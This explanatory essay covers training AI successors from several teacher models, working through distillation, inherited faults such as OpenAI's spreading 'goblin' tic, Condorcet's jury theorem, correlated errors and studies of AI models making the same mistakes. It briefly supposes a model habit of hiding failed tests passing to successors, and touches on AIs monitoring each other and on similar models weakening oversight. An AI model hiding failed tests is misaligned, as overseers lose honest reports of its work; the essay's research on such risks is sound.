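# Training AI Successors from Several Teachers and Lineages

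## How successors learn from earlier models, and the case for several teachers

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. People wrote nearly all the text used to train early models, but developers now also train new models on text that older models have written, scored or judged. A new model trained this way is a successor. An earlier model that supplies some of the training signal is a teacher, and the model that learns from it is a student.

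Training a successor from several teachers means drawing its training signal from more than one source, such as several earlier models, or models and people together. Engineers do it mostly to combine skills, but there is also a safety argument for it. A single teacher's mistakes or bad habits can pass into the successor, and several teachers with different mistakes might correct one another. As with any group, the teachers would be more reliable together than individually only if they did not all make the same mistakes.

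### What passes from one model to the next

Much of what outsiders know about current practice comes from disclosures required by law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of the content used to train it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) covers a model that reached the European market in December 2025. It lists GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family among the sources of synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI models. Specialised internal models and some third-party models also contributed. The training text included human work as well, such as ordinary web pages and examples of office work created by experienced professionals. OpenAI put the total above 10 trillion tokens of text but did not give the share that came from models.

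Anthropic, the developer of Claude, discloses less about which models generated its synthetic training data. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions "synthetic data generated by other models" without naming them. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) attributes some of the synthetic data to Anthropic models that are not on the market. Nobody outside the company can test those teachers or find out whether they share faults.

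The simplest way for one model to learn from another is to train on text the other has written, such as a worked solution or a conversation, as it would on text written by a person. This is a form of distillation, which means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs or its probabilities for each next token. Copying the probabilities conveys more than copying the text. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a teacher that labels a picture of a cat with probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The label "cat" alone would leave out the resemblance to a fox.

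For an example with text, suppose a story runs "Something had killed the hens in the night, and the tracks were those of a", and the teacher assigns the same four probabilities to the next word. The student begins with 0.40 for cat, 0.30 for fox, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for rabbit. To measure the gap, the training program takes each word, multiplies the teacher's probability p by the logarithm of p/q, where q is the student's probability, and adds up the results. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about 0.24 here. Each training step adjusts the student's weights to reduce it, and it reaches zero when the student's four probabilities equal the teacher's.

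Nothing in that sum refers to the right answer. If a fox killed the hens, the student still ends at zero, with 0.72 on the wrong animal. Developers can add a second term that rewards a match with a known correct answer, and a weight that sets how much the teacher counts beside it. Even then, as Fang and colleagues point out, a biased teacher pulls the student towards wrong targets. (There is a separate difficulty: a student that has practised only on other people's or other models' text can go astray once it has to continue its own. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token, is a response to that.)

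A model can also learn from another model's judgements. Developers steer a model towards the answers they want with preference labels, which record which of two answers is better. Anthropic gets some of these labels from crowd workers and others from Claude. In a post about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character the company wants Claude to have, Anthropic reported that Claude writes conversations and ranks possible responses, and that both can go into training future versions. Developers can also have an AI judge score a model's answers and use the scores directly as training rewards. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so earlier models contributed to the standard for Claude's character as well as to the labels.

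A lineage is a line of models linked by shared starting weights or by training on one another's outputs. The weights can come from a checkpoint, a copy of the model that its developer saves during training and can start from again. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a lineage of shared weights, in which Google built each later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family on Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 descends from earlier models through training data. According to OpenAI, it learned from text that earlier models wrote but is not a modified version of any earlier model.

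Models can also inherit behaviour through data from another company's models, which makes the descent hard to see. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between models may be inherited, because distillation and synthetic data are so common. *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a study of nine models from six families, found that the Chinese Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT models behaved about as similarly as members of a single family. Possible explanations include common ancestry and similar training text.

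### The trouble with a single source

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic that spread through several models along these channels. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and by GPT-5.4 users were noticing. Much of the use came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Some of the models' own answers then became training examples. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 (the data for the later, more targeted stage of training), and GPT-5.5 used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had the Nerdy personality. The copied examples were probably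 only part of the cause, because the tic had also spread during reward training to answers that the model gave without the Nerdy prompt.

Goblins are harmless, but a false belief about a drug or a habit of hiding failed tests could spread the same way. A deployed model usually runs as many copies with identical weights, so a fault in them is present in every conversation at once.

A bias could also grow from one model to the next. Quintin Pope, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, imagined a developer using a model with a slight bias against some group of people to remove implausible passages from the next model's training text. The filter discards favourable passages about the group a little too often, so the next model has a stronger bias and discards more of them when it filters text for its own successor. This was a thought experiment, but developers commonly use models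 to select their successors' training data.

Parents pass on their errors, but a child also learns from friends, school and books, and there is a fair chance that one of these will contradict a mistaken idea from home. If the child keeps the idea anyway, the error has passed to only one person. Pope attributes human values mostly to experience and the brain's reward circuitry, and most drift in those values to changes in culture. This is some reason to think that the mix of sources matters for people as well. Still, parents, schoolteachers and writers from the same time and place share many errors, so a child can learn from all of them without ever hearing those errors corrected.

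### Four proposals and an objection

The most direct way to give a successor more than one source is to use several teacher models at once. Fang and colleagues describe the standard form, in which the student learns from a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. The weights can favour whichever teacher is more reliable on a given input.

A developer could also keep its older models and checkpoints and train the successor on their pooled output, using them as an ensemble. GPT-5.2 already had several predecessors as sources, though OpenAI gave a different purpose for some of the synthetic data, which was to fill in domains, languages and tasks where training material was scarce.

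Another proposal is to mix human data with AI data. Pope suggested keeping a strong connection to human-generated text to guard against a gradual shift in what a model's words mean. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on such a mixture but have not published the proportions.

The remaining proposal is for developers to deploy copies of a model that differ from one another, so that no one fault is in all of them. Developers could then use the varied records of the copies' work to train the next successor. Two posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, discuss similar ideas. *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory* calls for several powerful AI guardians that monitor each other and are trained entirely separately, though its author admits to being unsure that this would work. *Redundant AI alignment* uses a mathematical model to examine whether many copies of one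 AI could keep each other in check. It concludes that the copies would probably help at first but less over time, and could make things worse under some assumptions. Both posts are about AIs policing each other, and neither shows that a successor would learn better from a varied population of models.

The objection that matters most to all four came up in a forum discussion of a related idea. *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (RogerDearnaley, 2024) proposed training a model entirely on synthetic text in which AIs always behave well, and suggested that several such models could check each other's behaviour and moral reasoning. A reader replied that whoever creates the training data, with or without AI help, will make systematic errors, and that every instance trained on those data will have them. Running more instances would therefore add little, because they would tend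 to fail in the same places. RogerDearnaley accepted this, but answered that the first model need only be good enough to help find its own flaws and re-edit the data for its successor. The reader doubted that a model that had learned the errors as truth could help find them.

A small experiment supports the reader's view. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two AI judges trained from the same Qwen model by the same procedure, differing only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that the mistakes always coincide. Between different models, the average was 0.24. Changing the seed therefore added little variety, and even different models' errors were not independent.

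### The argument in four premises

The case for several teachers needs four things to be true:

1. (Fault-copying) A single teacher's faults are copied into its successor.
2. (Independence) Different teachers have different faults.
3. (Competence) Each teacher is right more often than wrong on the question at issue.
4. (Combination) Training combines the teachers so that the faults they do not share drop out.

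If all four conditions hold, a successor with several teachers should have fewer faults than a successor with one. Independence and competence are also the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter.

The goblin example and the arithmetic of distillation both support the claim that students copy their teachers' faults. The copying may extend further than either suggests, because in subliminal learning a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that do not mention the trait. Using several teachers is a limited remedy, because a student copies a fault that all its teachers share just as readily as one that only a single teacher has.

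Two teachers' errors are independent if, given the question and its right answer, one teacher's mistake makes the other's no more likely. Suppose each teacher errs on one question in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question in a hundred. If their errors always coincide, both will be wrong on one in ten, and the second teacher adds nothing. Shared training text or a shared ancestor makes real teachers' errors coincide more often, which moves the rate towards one in ten.

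The competence premise can fail even for excellent models, because it applies to each question separately. Teachers that are right about nearly everything may still be mostly wrong about one kind of case, and on those cases a larger group is more likely to settle on the wrong answer. Fang and colleagues note that a slightly less accurate teacher can be better to learn from if its probabilities more closely match how often it is right.

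Combining teachers can reduce an error without removing it. In the example of the tracks by the henhouse, one teacher assigns 0.72 to cat and 0.20 to fox, while two others assign 0.10 to cat and 0.80 to fox. An equal average gives fox 0.60 and cat about 0.31, so the right answer, fox, now leads. But a student that copies the average will still write "cat" about three times as often as a student of either sound teacher would.

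Some current systems send each prompt to a single teacher instead of averaging across several. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes one student with twelve specialist teachers. This is a sensible way to merge skills, but the student also learns a specialist's faults, because no other teacher gives feedback on the same prompt to counteract them. The merging does not always work as intended, either. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, tried this kind of routing on models of three sizes and found that the student did not beat one taught by the best single specialist. Feedback from the instruction-following teacher varied several times more than feedback from the mathematics teacher. It dominated the student's updates, and the student gained little of the mathematics teacher's advantage.

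## What the jury theorem and the wisdom of crowds require

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about groups that decide by majority vote. The group chooses between two options, one of which is correct regardless of how the group votes. Philosophers dispute whether questions of value have correct answers in this sense. The theorem assumes that the number of voters is odd, that their votes are independent, and that each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, above one half but below 1. Under these conditions, each additional pair of voters makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

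The majority becomes almost certain to be right in a large group because of the law of large numbers. With many independent votes, the share of correct ones settles close to p, so if p is 0.7, about 70% of the votes are correct, which is a comfortable majority. Mossel (2020) points out in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* that mathematicians already knew this law in Condorcet's day, so Condorcet's new contribution was to show that the majority becomes steadily more likely to be right as the group grows.

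If two voters join a group of seven, they can change the result only when the seven have split four to three. When the four are right, both newcomers must be wrong to overturn the result. With p at 0.7, the chance of such a split followed by two wrong votes is about 2.0%. When the four are wrong, both newcomers must be right to correct the result, and the combined chance is about 4.8%. The ratio of corrections to new errors is p to 1 − p, here seven to three, whatever the size of the group, so adding a pair makes the majority more accurate whenever p is above one half.

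The figure for nine voters is the sum of the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes. The chance of exactly k correct votes is the number of ways to pick k voters out of nine, times 0.7^k, times 0.3^(9 − k). These chances are 17.2%, 26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. With twenty-five such voters, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

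When independent voters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority overrules a correct voter more often than it corrects a mistaken one. Nine such voters reach a correct majority about 27% of the time, and 101 do so about 2% of the time. Independence makes the result worse here, since nine perfect copies of one such voter would be right 40% of the time.

### How good the voters must be

When the theorem is applied to a successor's teachers, p should be set separately for each question. A given model may answer a question the same way every time, so p can be defined as the share of all the teachers a developer might have trained that would answer that question correctly. If p is 0.2, a majority of nine independent teachers will be right only about 2% of the time.

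Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asked how likely the theorem's conclusion is for someone who knows nothing about the voters' competence. He represented this ignorance by drawing each voter's probability of being correct, p, separately from a distribution centred on one half. He proved that a growing group of independent voters then almost surely fails to become reliable. This result depends on drawing each p separately. If all the voters shared one unknown p, it might well be above one half, and the group would then become more reliable as it grew. Still, a vote cannot show that the voters are competent, so evidence of teacher models' competence has to come from elsewhere, such as answers that people have checked.

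The voters need not be equally accurate. As a group of independent voters grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if the voters' average accuracy stays fixed above one half. But adding a weak voter can make a strong group less accurate. Romaniega Sancho gives the example of two experts who are right 90% of the time and three weaker voters who are right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either expert alone. Weighting the votes raises the figure to 92.7%, because the weaker voters then decide the result only when the experts disagree. The best weight for an independent voter with accuracy p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives each expert here more than five times the weight of a weaker voter. Using this rule requires knowing each voter's accuracy.

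A fixed budget forces a choice between one good voter and several weaker ones. Arrhenius and Markström studied this choice for committees in *More, better or different?* (2024). In their simplest model, a voter's accuracy starts at one half and rises in proportion to the time spent on the issue. If one person has enough time to reach 80%, three people who split that time reach only 60% each, and their majority is right about 65% of the time. The committee can beat the single voter only if its members learn more than twice as fast as someone working alone, perhaps by dividing up the fact-finding. A developer who splits one training budget among several teachers faces the same kind of trade-off, but these numbers do not carry over to AI because a model's accuracy does not rise linearly with spending.

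Most questions that people ask a language model also have more than two possible answers, which loosens the requirement. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes a version of the theorem for any number of options, in which the right answer must attract more support on average than each wrong answer, by some fixed margin. Teachers that are right 40% of the time could meet this condition if their wrong answers were spread over many different mistakes. A popular misconception would prevent this by concentrating the wrong answers on one option.

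### Common causes

Voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes. *Jury Theorems*, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), explains that a secret ballot does not make votes independent, because jurors hear the same witnesses, use the same concepts and sit in the same hot room. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, it is more likely that a witness was misleading, and so more likely that the other jurors are wrong too. Similarly, if two companies with no contact train models on the same encyclopaedia, an error in it could end up in both models.

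Suppose that the common sources are sound on five questions in six, and that each teacher gets those questions right 80% of the time. On the remaining sixth, the sources are misleading and each teacher is right only 20% of the time. Within each kind of question, the votes are independent. Each teacher is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of nine is right about 82% of the time instead of 90%. On the misleading questions, the majority is right about 2% of the time, compared with 20% for a single teacher. Even with an unlimited number of teachers, the majority would be right on only five questions in six, or 83%.

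The correlation between two teachers' errors in this example is about 0.24 across all the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* happened to report the same average correlation for different real models. A correlation of this size can therefore arise without any copying.

The example also shows why it matters to define independence given the question. If we already know that the sources on a question are misleading, one teacher's mistake gives no further evidence about whether another teacher is mistaken, so the votes count as independent. But the competence condition now fails for that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a fundamental tension: the more common causes one takes as given, the more plausible independence becomes, and the less plausible it is that voters are always better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann have proved a theorem that allows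 for this. It requires independence given the common causes, and competence that is at least as likely to be a given amount above chance as the same amount below it. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the common causes favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

Errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others. If every teacher were right on 85% of the easy half of a test and 55% of the hard half, errors would cluster on the hard half, with a correlation of about 0.11 over the whole test. Yet a majority vote of enough independent teachers would get nearly everything right, because they are better than chance on both halves. A correlation measured over a whole test can therefore mislead, because adding teachers helps when questions merely vary in difficulty, but not when most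 teachers are wrong on the same questions.

### The effective number of votes

Correlated votes still contain some information, and the effective number of votes measures how much. Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be its variance, which for a voter with accuracy p is p(1 − p). For simplicity, give every pair of voters the same correlation r. The variance of the total then has n terms of size v, one for each voter, and n(n − 1) terms of size rv, one for each voter paired with each other voter. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

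v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent votes the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/r. Leslie Kish used the formula in survey sampling to account for respondents who resemble one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Their nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones, and an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth about 2.6.

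| Error correlation | 3 votes are worth | 9 votes are worth | 100 votes are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.24 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.39, increasing the number of votes from nine to a hundred adds the equivalent of about a third of an independent vote. Lowering the correlation to 0.24 with the same nine votes adds nearly one.

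In 1992 the economist Krishna Ladha proved a jury theorem for dependent voters that uses only the average correlation between pairs. In the form that Arrhenius and Markström give, it sets a minimum for the probability of a correct majority. If all voters have the same accuracy p, and m is the effective number of votes, the minimum works out as:

(p − ½)² / ((p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m)

The minimum approaches 1 if m grows without limit, which happens when the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the group gets larger. A crowd therefore does not need full independence. If the correlation stays fixed, however, m levels off and so does the minimum. The minimum is also very conservative. For nine independent voters at 70% accuracy it is only 63%, while the true figure is 90%. For the same group size and accuracy, a correlation of 0.39 lowers the minimum to 29%.

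A majority vote is more reliable when voters' errors are negatively correlated than when they are independent. Arrhenius and Markström describe a group in which a different bare majority is right each time. With nine voters, exactly five would be right on each question. The majority would never be wrong, even though each voter would be right only 56% of the time. Nobody should expect this from real teachers, but it shows that a group's reliability depends on how its members' mistakes overlap.

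### The same correlation, different majorities

The average correlation between voters does not determine how often their majority is right. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculated the majority's accuracy for three voters who are each right 75% of the time. If their votes were independent, the majority would be right 84% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, it could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time.

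At the lower end of that range, two of the three voters are wrong together 30% of the time, and all three are never wrong at once. Two mistakes are enough to lose the vote. At the upper end, mistakes are made either by one voter or by all three. The other two voters outvote a lone mistake, and when all three are wrong, the third mistake doesn't change the result. Some positively correlated groups therefore do better than independent ones.

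Suppose nine voters are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.39 between their votes. This happens if all nine copy a single source, itself right 70% of the time, on 39% of questions and vote independently on the rest. When they vote independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 0.39 × 0.70 + 0.61 × 0.90, or about 82%.

Alternatively, each voter might decide separately whether to follow an opinion leader who is right 70% of the time. Karge shows that if each voter follows the leader with probability π and the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π². A correlation of 0.39 therefore means that each voter follows the leader about 62% of the time. When the leader is wrong, most of the nine voters are usually wrong too, so the majority is right only about 72% of the time overall.

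| How the votes arise | Error correlation | Nine voters | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| All copy one source on 39% of questions | 0.39 | 82% | 88% |
| Each separately follows a leader 62% of the time | 0.39 | 72% | 70% |

In the last case, extra voters make the group slightly worse, because a very large group reproduces the leader's verdict. Karge's threshold is the level of influence below which a large group can overcome a mistaken leader. If voters are 70% accurate, each must follow the leader less than about 29% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08.

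A common shortcut for estimating how often a majority is right is to put the effective number of votes into a bell curve. With 2.18 effective votes, the expected share of correct votes is about 0.64 standard deviations above one half, which gives an estimate of 74%. That is close to the result with a leader and well below the result with a single copied source. The shortcut can mislead because the effective number matches the spread of the vote share but not the shape of its distribution, and the majority's accuracy depends on both. The effective number is a fair summary of how much information the votes contain, but finding out how often a group of teachers is right requires counting the cases in which its majority is correct.

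Correlation also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence. If nine independent voters at 70% accuracy all agree, they are right 99.95% of the time. If they all copy one source on 39% of questions, a unanimous verdict is right only about 72% of the time, barely above one voter's 70%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that good independent advisers should often disagree. With 20 such advisers at 90% accuracy, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two advisers take each side on about 61% of questions. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of such splits a "dissent deficit". A deficit that remains after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy is a sign that the advisers are not independent.

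### Averaging numerical estimates

The phrase "wisdom of crowds" often refers to averages of numerical guesses, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose that n teachers each estimate some quantity. Each estimate misses the truth by a fixed amount, the teacher's bias, plus a random amount that averages zero. The error of the group's average is then the average bias plus the average of the random parts. Squaring this and taking the expected value leaves the square of the average bias and the variance of the averaged random parts. That variance is again a sum over n teachers and n(n − 1) pairs, divided by n². The result is:

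expected squared error = b² + v/n + (1 − 1/n)c

Here b is the average bias, v is the average variance of the teachers' estimates, and c is the average covariance between pairs of estimates, which measures how far their random errors move together. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to Ueda and Nakano in 1996. If every estimate has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, the last two terms add up to v divided by the effective number of votes.

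For example, nine teachers might estimate the highest safe dose of a drug, which is 100 milligrams. An influential textbook overstates the dose, so each teacher's estimates are 10 milligrams too high on average, with a variance of 400. One teacher's expected squared error is 100 + 400 = 500, a typical miss of about 22 milligrams. If the teachers' random errors are independent, the average of all nine estimates has an expected squared error of 144, a typical miss of 12 milligrams. If those errors have a correlation of 0.39, the expected squared error is 283, a typical miss of about 17 milligrams.

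Nine teachers therefore do clearly better than one, even though they are far from independent. When teachers have the same bias and variance, averaging helps as long as their random errors are not perfectly correlated. But with unlimited teachers the expected squared error falls only to 256, of which 156 comes from the covariance and 100 from the textbook's bias. If the random errors were completely independent, the 156 would vanish, but the 100 would remain because the bias term does not depend on the number of teachers, n.

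A related identity doesn't involve probabilities and holds for any set of guesses. The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the guesses minus their average squared distance from the average guess. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem, in which the distance term is the group's diversity. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) had derived the same identity for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the distance term the ambiguity and allowed for unequal weights.

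If the true value is 100 and three teachers guess 90, 110 and 130, their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average about 367. The average guess is 110, and the three guesses' squared distances from it are 400, 0 and 400, which average about 267. The difference between the two averages is 100, exactly the squared error of the average guess.

Because diversity is never negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. The best teacher may still be more accurate than the average guess. In the drug example, the expected diversity of the nine correlated teachers is about 217, which accounts for the whole drop in expected squared error from 500 for a single teacher to 283 for the group. Teachers' estimates can differ because their random errors are not perfectly correlated or because their biases differ. If the textbook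 raised every estimate by another 10 milligrams, diversity would not change, because the distances between the estimates would stay the same, and the group's answer would also rise by 10 milligrams.

Wood and colleagues saw something similar with decision trees, simple models that predict by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained each tree on a different random sample of housing data and averaged the predictions. As they added trees, diversity rose and the error fell, but the average bias did not change.

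A developer should not necessarily make teachers as different as possible, because a teacher that guesses wildly adds error along with diversity. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, treat the best amount of diversity as a trade-off among bias, variance and covariance. Wood and colleagues compared groups of small networks with groups of larger ones at reading handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the larger ones did better as a group because they were better individually.

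Disagreement is more dangerous in a vote than in an average. If three of nine voters are wrong on a question, taking the majority reduces the error rate from the average voter's 33% to zero, but if six are wrong, it raises the error rate from 67% to 100%. Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of diversity on this kind of error always depends on the right answer, so nobody can tell from the disagreement alone whether it is helping.

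Distillation often uses probabilities instead of votes or single numbers. Wood and colleagues prove a similar identity for probabilities, but it requires a normalised geometric mean, which multiplies the teachers' probabilities for each option, takes the root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example of the tracks by the henhouse, ordinary averaging made fox about twice as likely as cat, and the geometric mean makes it about 2.6 times as likely. The identity does not imply that the geometric mean is the better rule in practice, and Wood and colleagues do not claim that it is.

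For numerical estimates, disagreement is useful even when nobody knows the right answer. The teachers' average squared error can never be smaller than their diversity, so wide disagreement proves that some of them are badly wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples for five small networks learning a square wave. For each new example, they compared the networks' outputs on 800 random inputs and requested the correct value for the input where the networks disagreed most. The networks learned significantly better than with randomly chosen examples. A developer could similarly direct human checkers to the questions on which teachers disagree, but the checkers would miss the textbook's error because the teachers can all give nearly the same wrong dose.

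## How far separately developed models make the same mistakes

Engineers tried to get independent errors from separate teams decades before large language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. A bug in one version does no harm if most of the others handle the same input correctly, so the method depends on the teams making unrelated mistakes.

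Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the teams apart is not enough. Take all the programs that competent teams might write for one specification, and let θ be the share of them that fail on a given input. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

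chance that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail on the same input would be (mean of θ)² alone, without the variance of θ added. That variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, so in practice two programs fail together more often than that. For teachers answering questions, θ is 1 − p, where p is the share of possible teachers that would get the question right.

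Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard and half of all possible programs fail on each of them, while no program fails on the other 90%. A program then fails on 5% of inputs on average. Two programs both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 2.5% of all inputs, compared with 0.25% (5% of 5%) if their failures were independent. A majority of three fails on half of the hard inputs, or 5% of all inputs, the same as a single program. If a quarter of programs failed on each of 20% of inputs instead, a single program would still fail on 5% of inputs, but a majority of three would fail on only 3.1%.

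This argument assumes that both teams draw on the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, considered teams that use deliberately different methods, so that each has its own pool. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other, and which can be negative. If one method leads to failures only on a certain 10% of inputs and the other only on a different 10%, the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence. Littlewood, in *The Impact of Diversity upon Common Mode Failures*, reached the same conclusion for redundant hardware, though only as a theoretical possibility. The benefit depends on finding two methods with different weaknesses, and it is not clear that two companies have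 done so if they train similar networks on much the same public text.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of the independence assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

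### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five AI coding tools. They gave the tools the original specification and varied the underlying model and the programming language, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed a screening test on 200 inputs. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

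Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions computed the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle will hold them if they form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several tools. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool.

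Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because groups of three failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. However, one bad program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of the single programs' failures. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173. The other two programs in a group reliably outvoted it, but voting could not help when two members failed together, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

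Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs by twelve models for 224 contest problems and compared the actual reliability of majority voting with what it would be if the programs failed independently. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independence would have brought. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. The researchers also read the faulty code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying fault, so counting shared failures can understate how much the models have in common.

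### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions show whether two mistaken models chose the same wrong option, which pass-or-fail tests of programs do not. This matters because wrong votes are easier to outvote when they are scattered across different options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company HuggingFace, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, and the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than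 others to anyone, but these models clearly do not scatter their mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs agreed most. On HuggingFace, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. Accuracy added about 5 points if both models were one standard deviation better than average. On Helm, the same developer added only 2.2 points, while accuracy added about 13.5. Someone who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they would expect from using different companies.

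Measuring similarity between accurate models takes some care. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they agree often without sharing any mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, that corrects for this:

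CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose there are four options and each model gives the right one an average probability of 0.7. Their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for the right answer plus 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 for the wrong ones, or 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

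Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both question sets, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and the trend may not hold among the far stronger models of late 2026. If it does, developers will find it harder to get variety from the teachers they most want to use.

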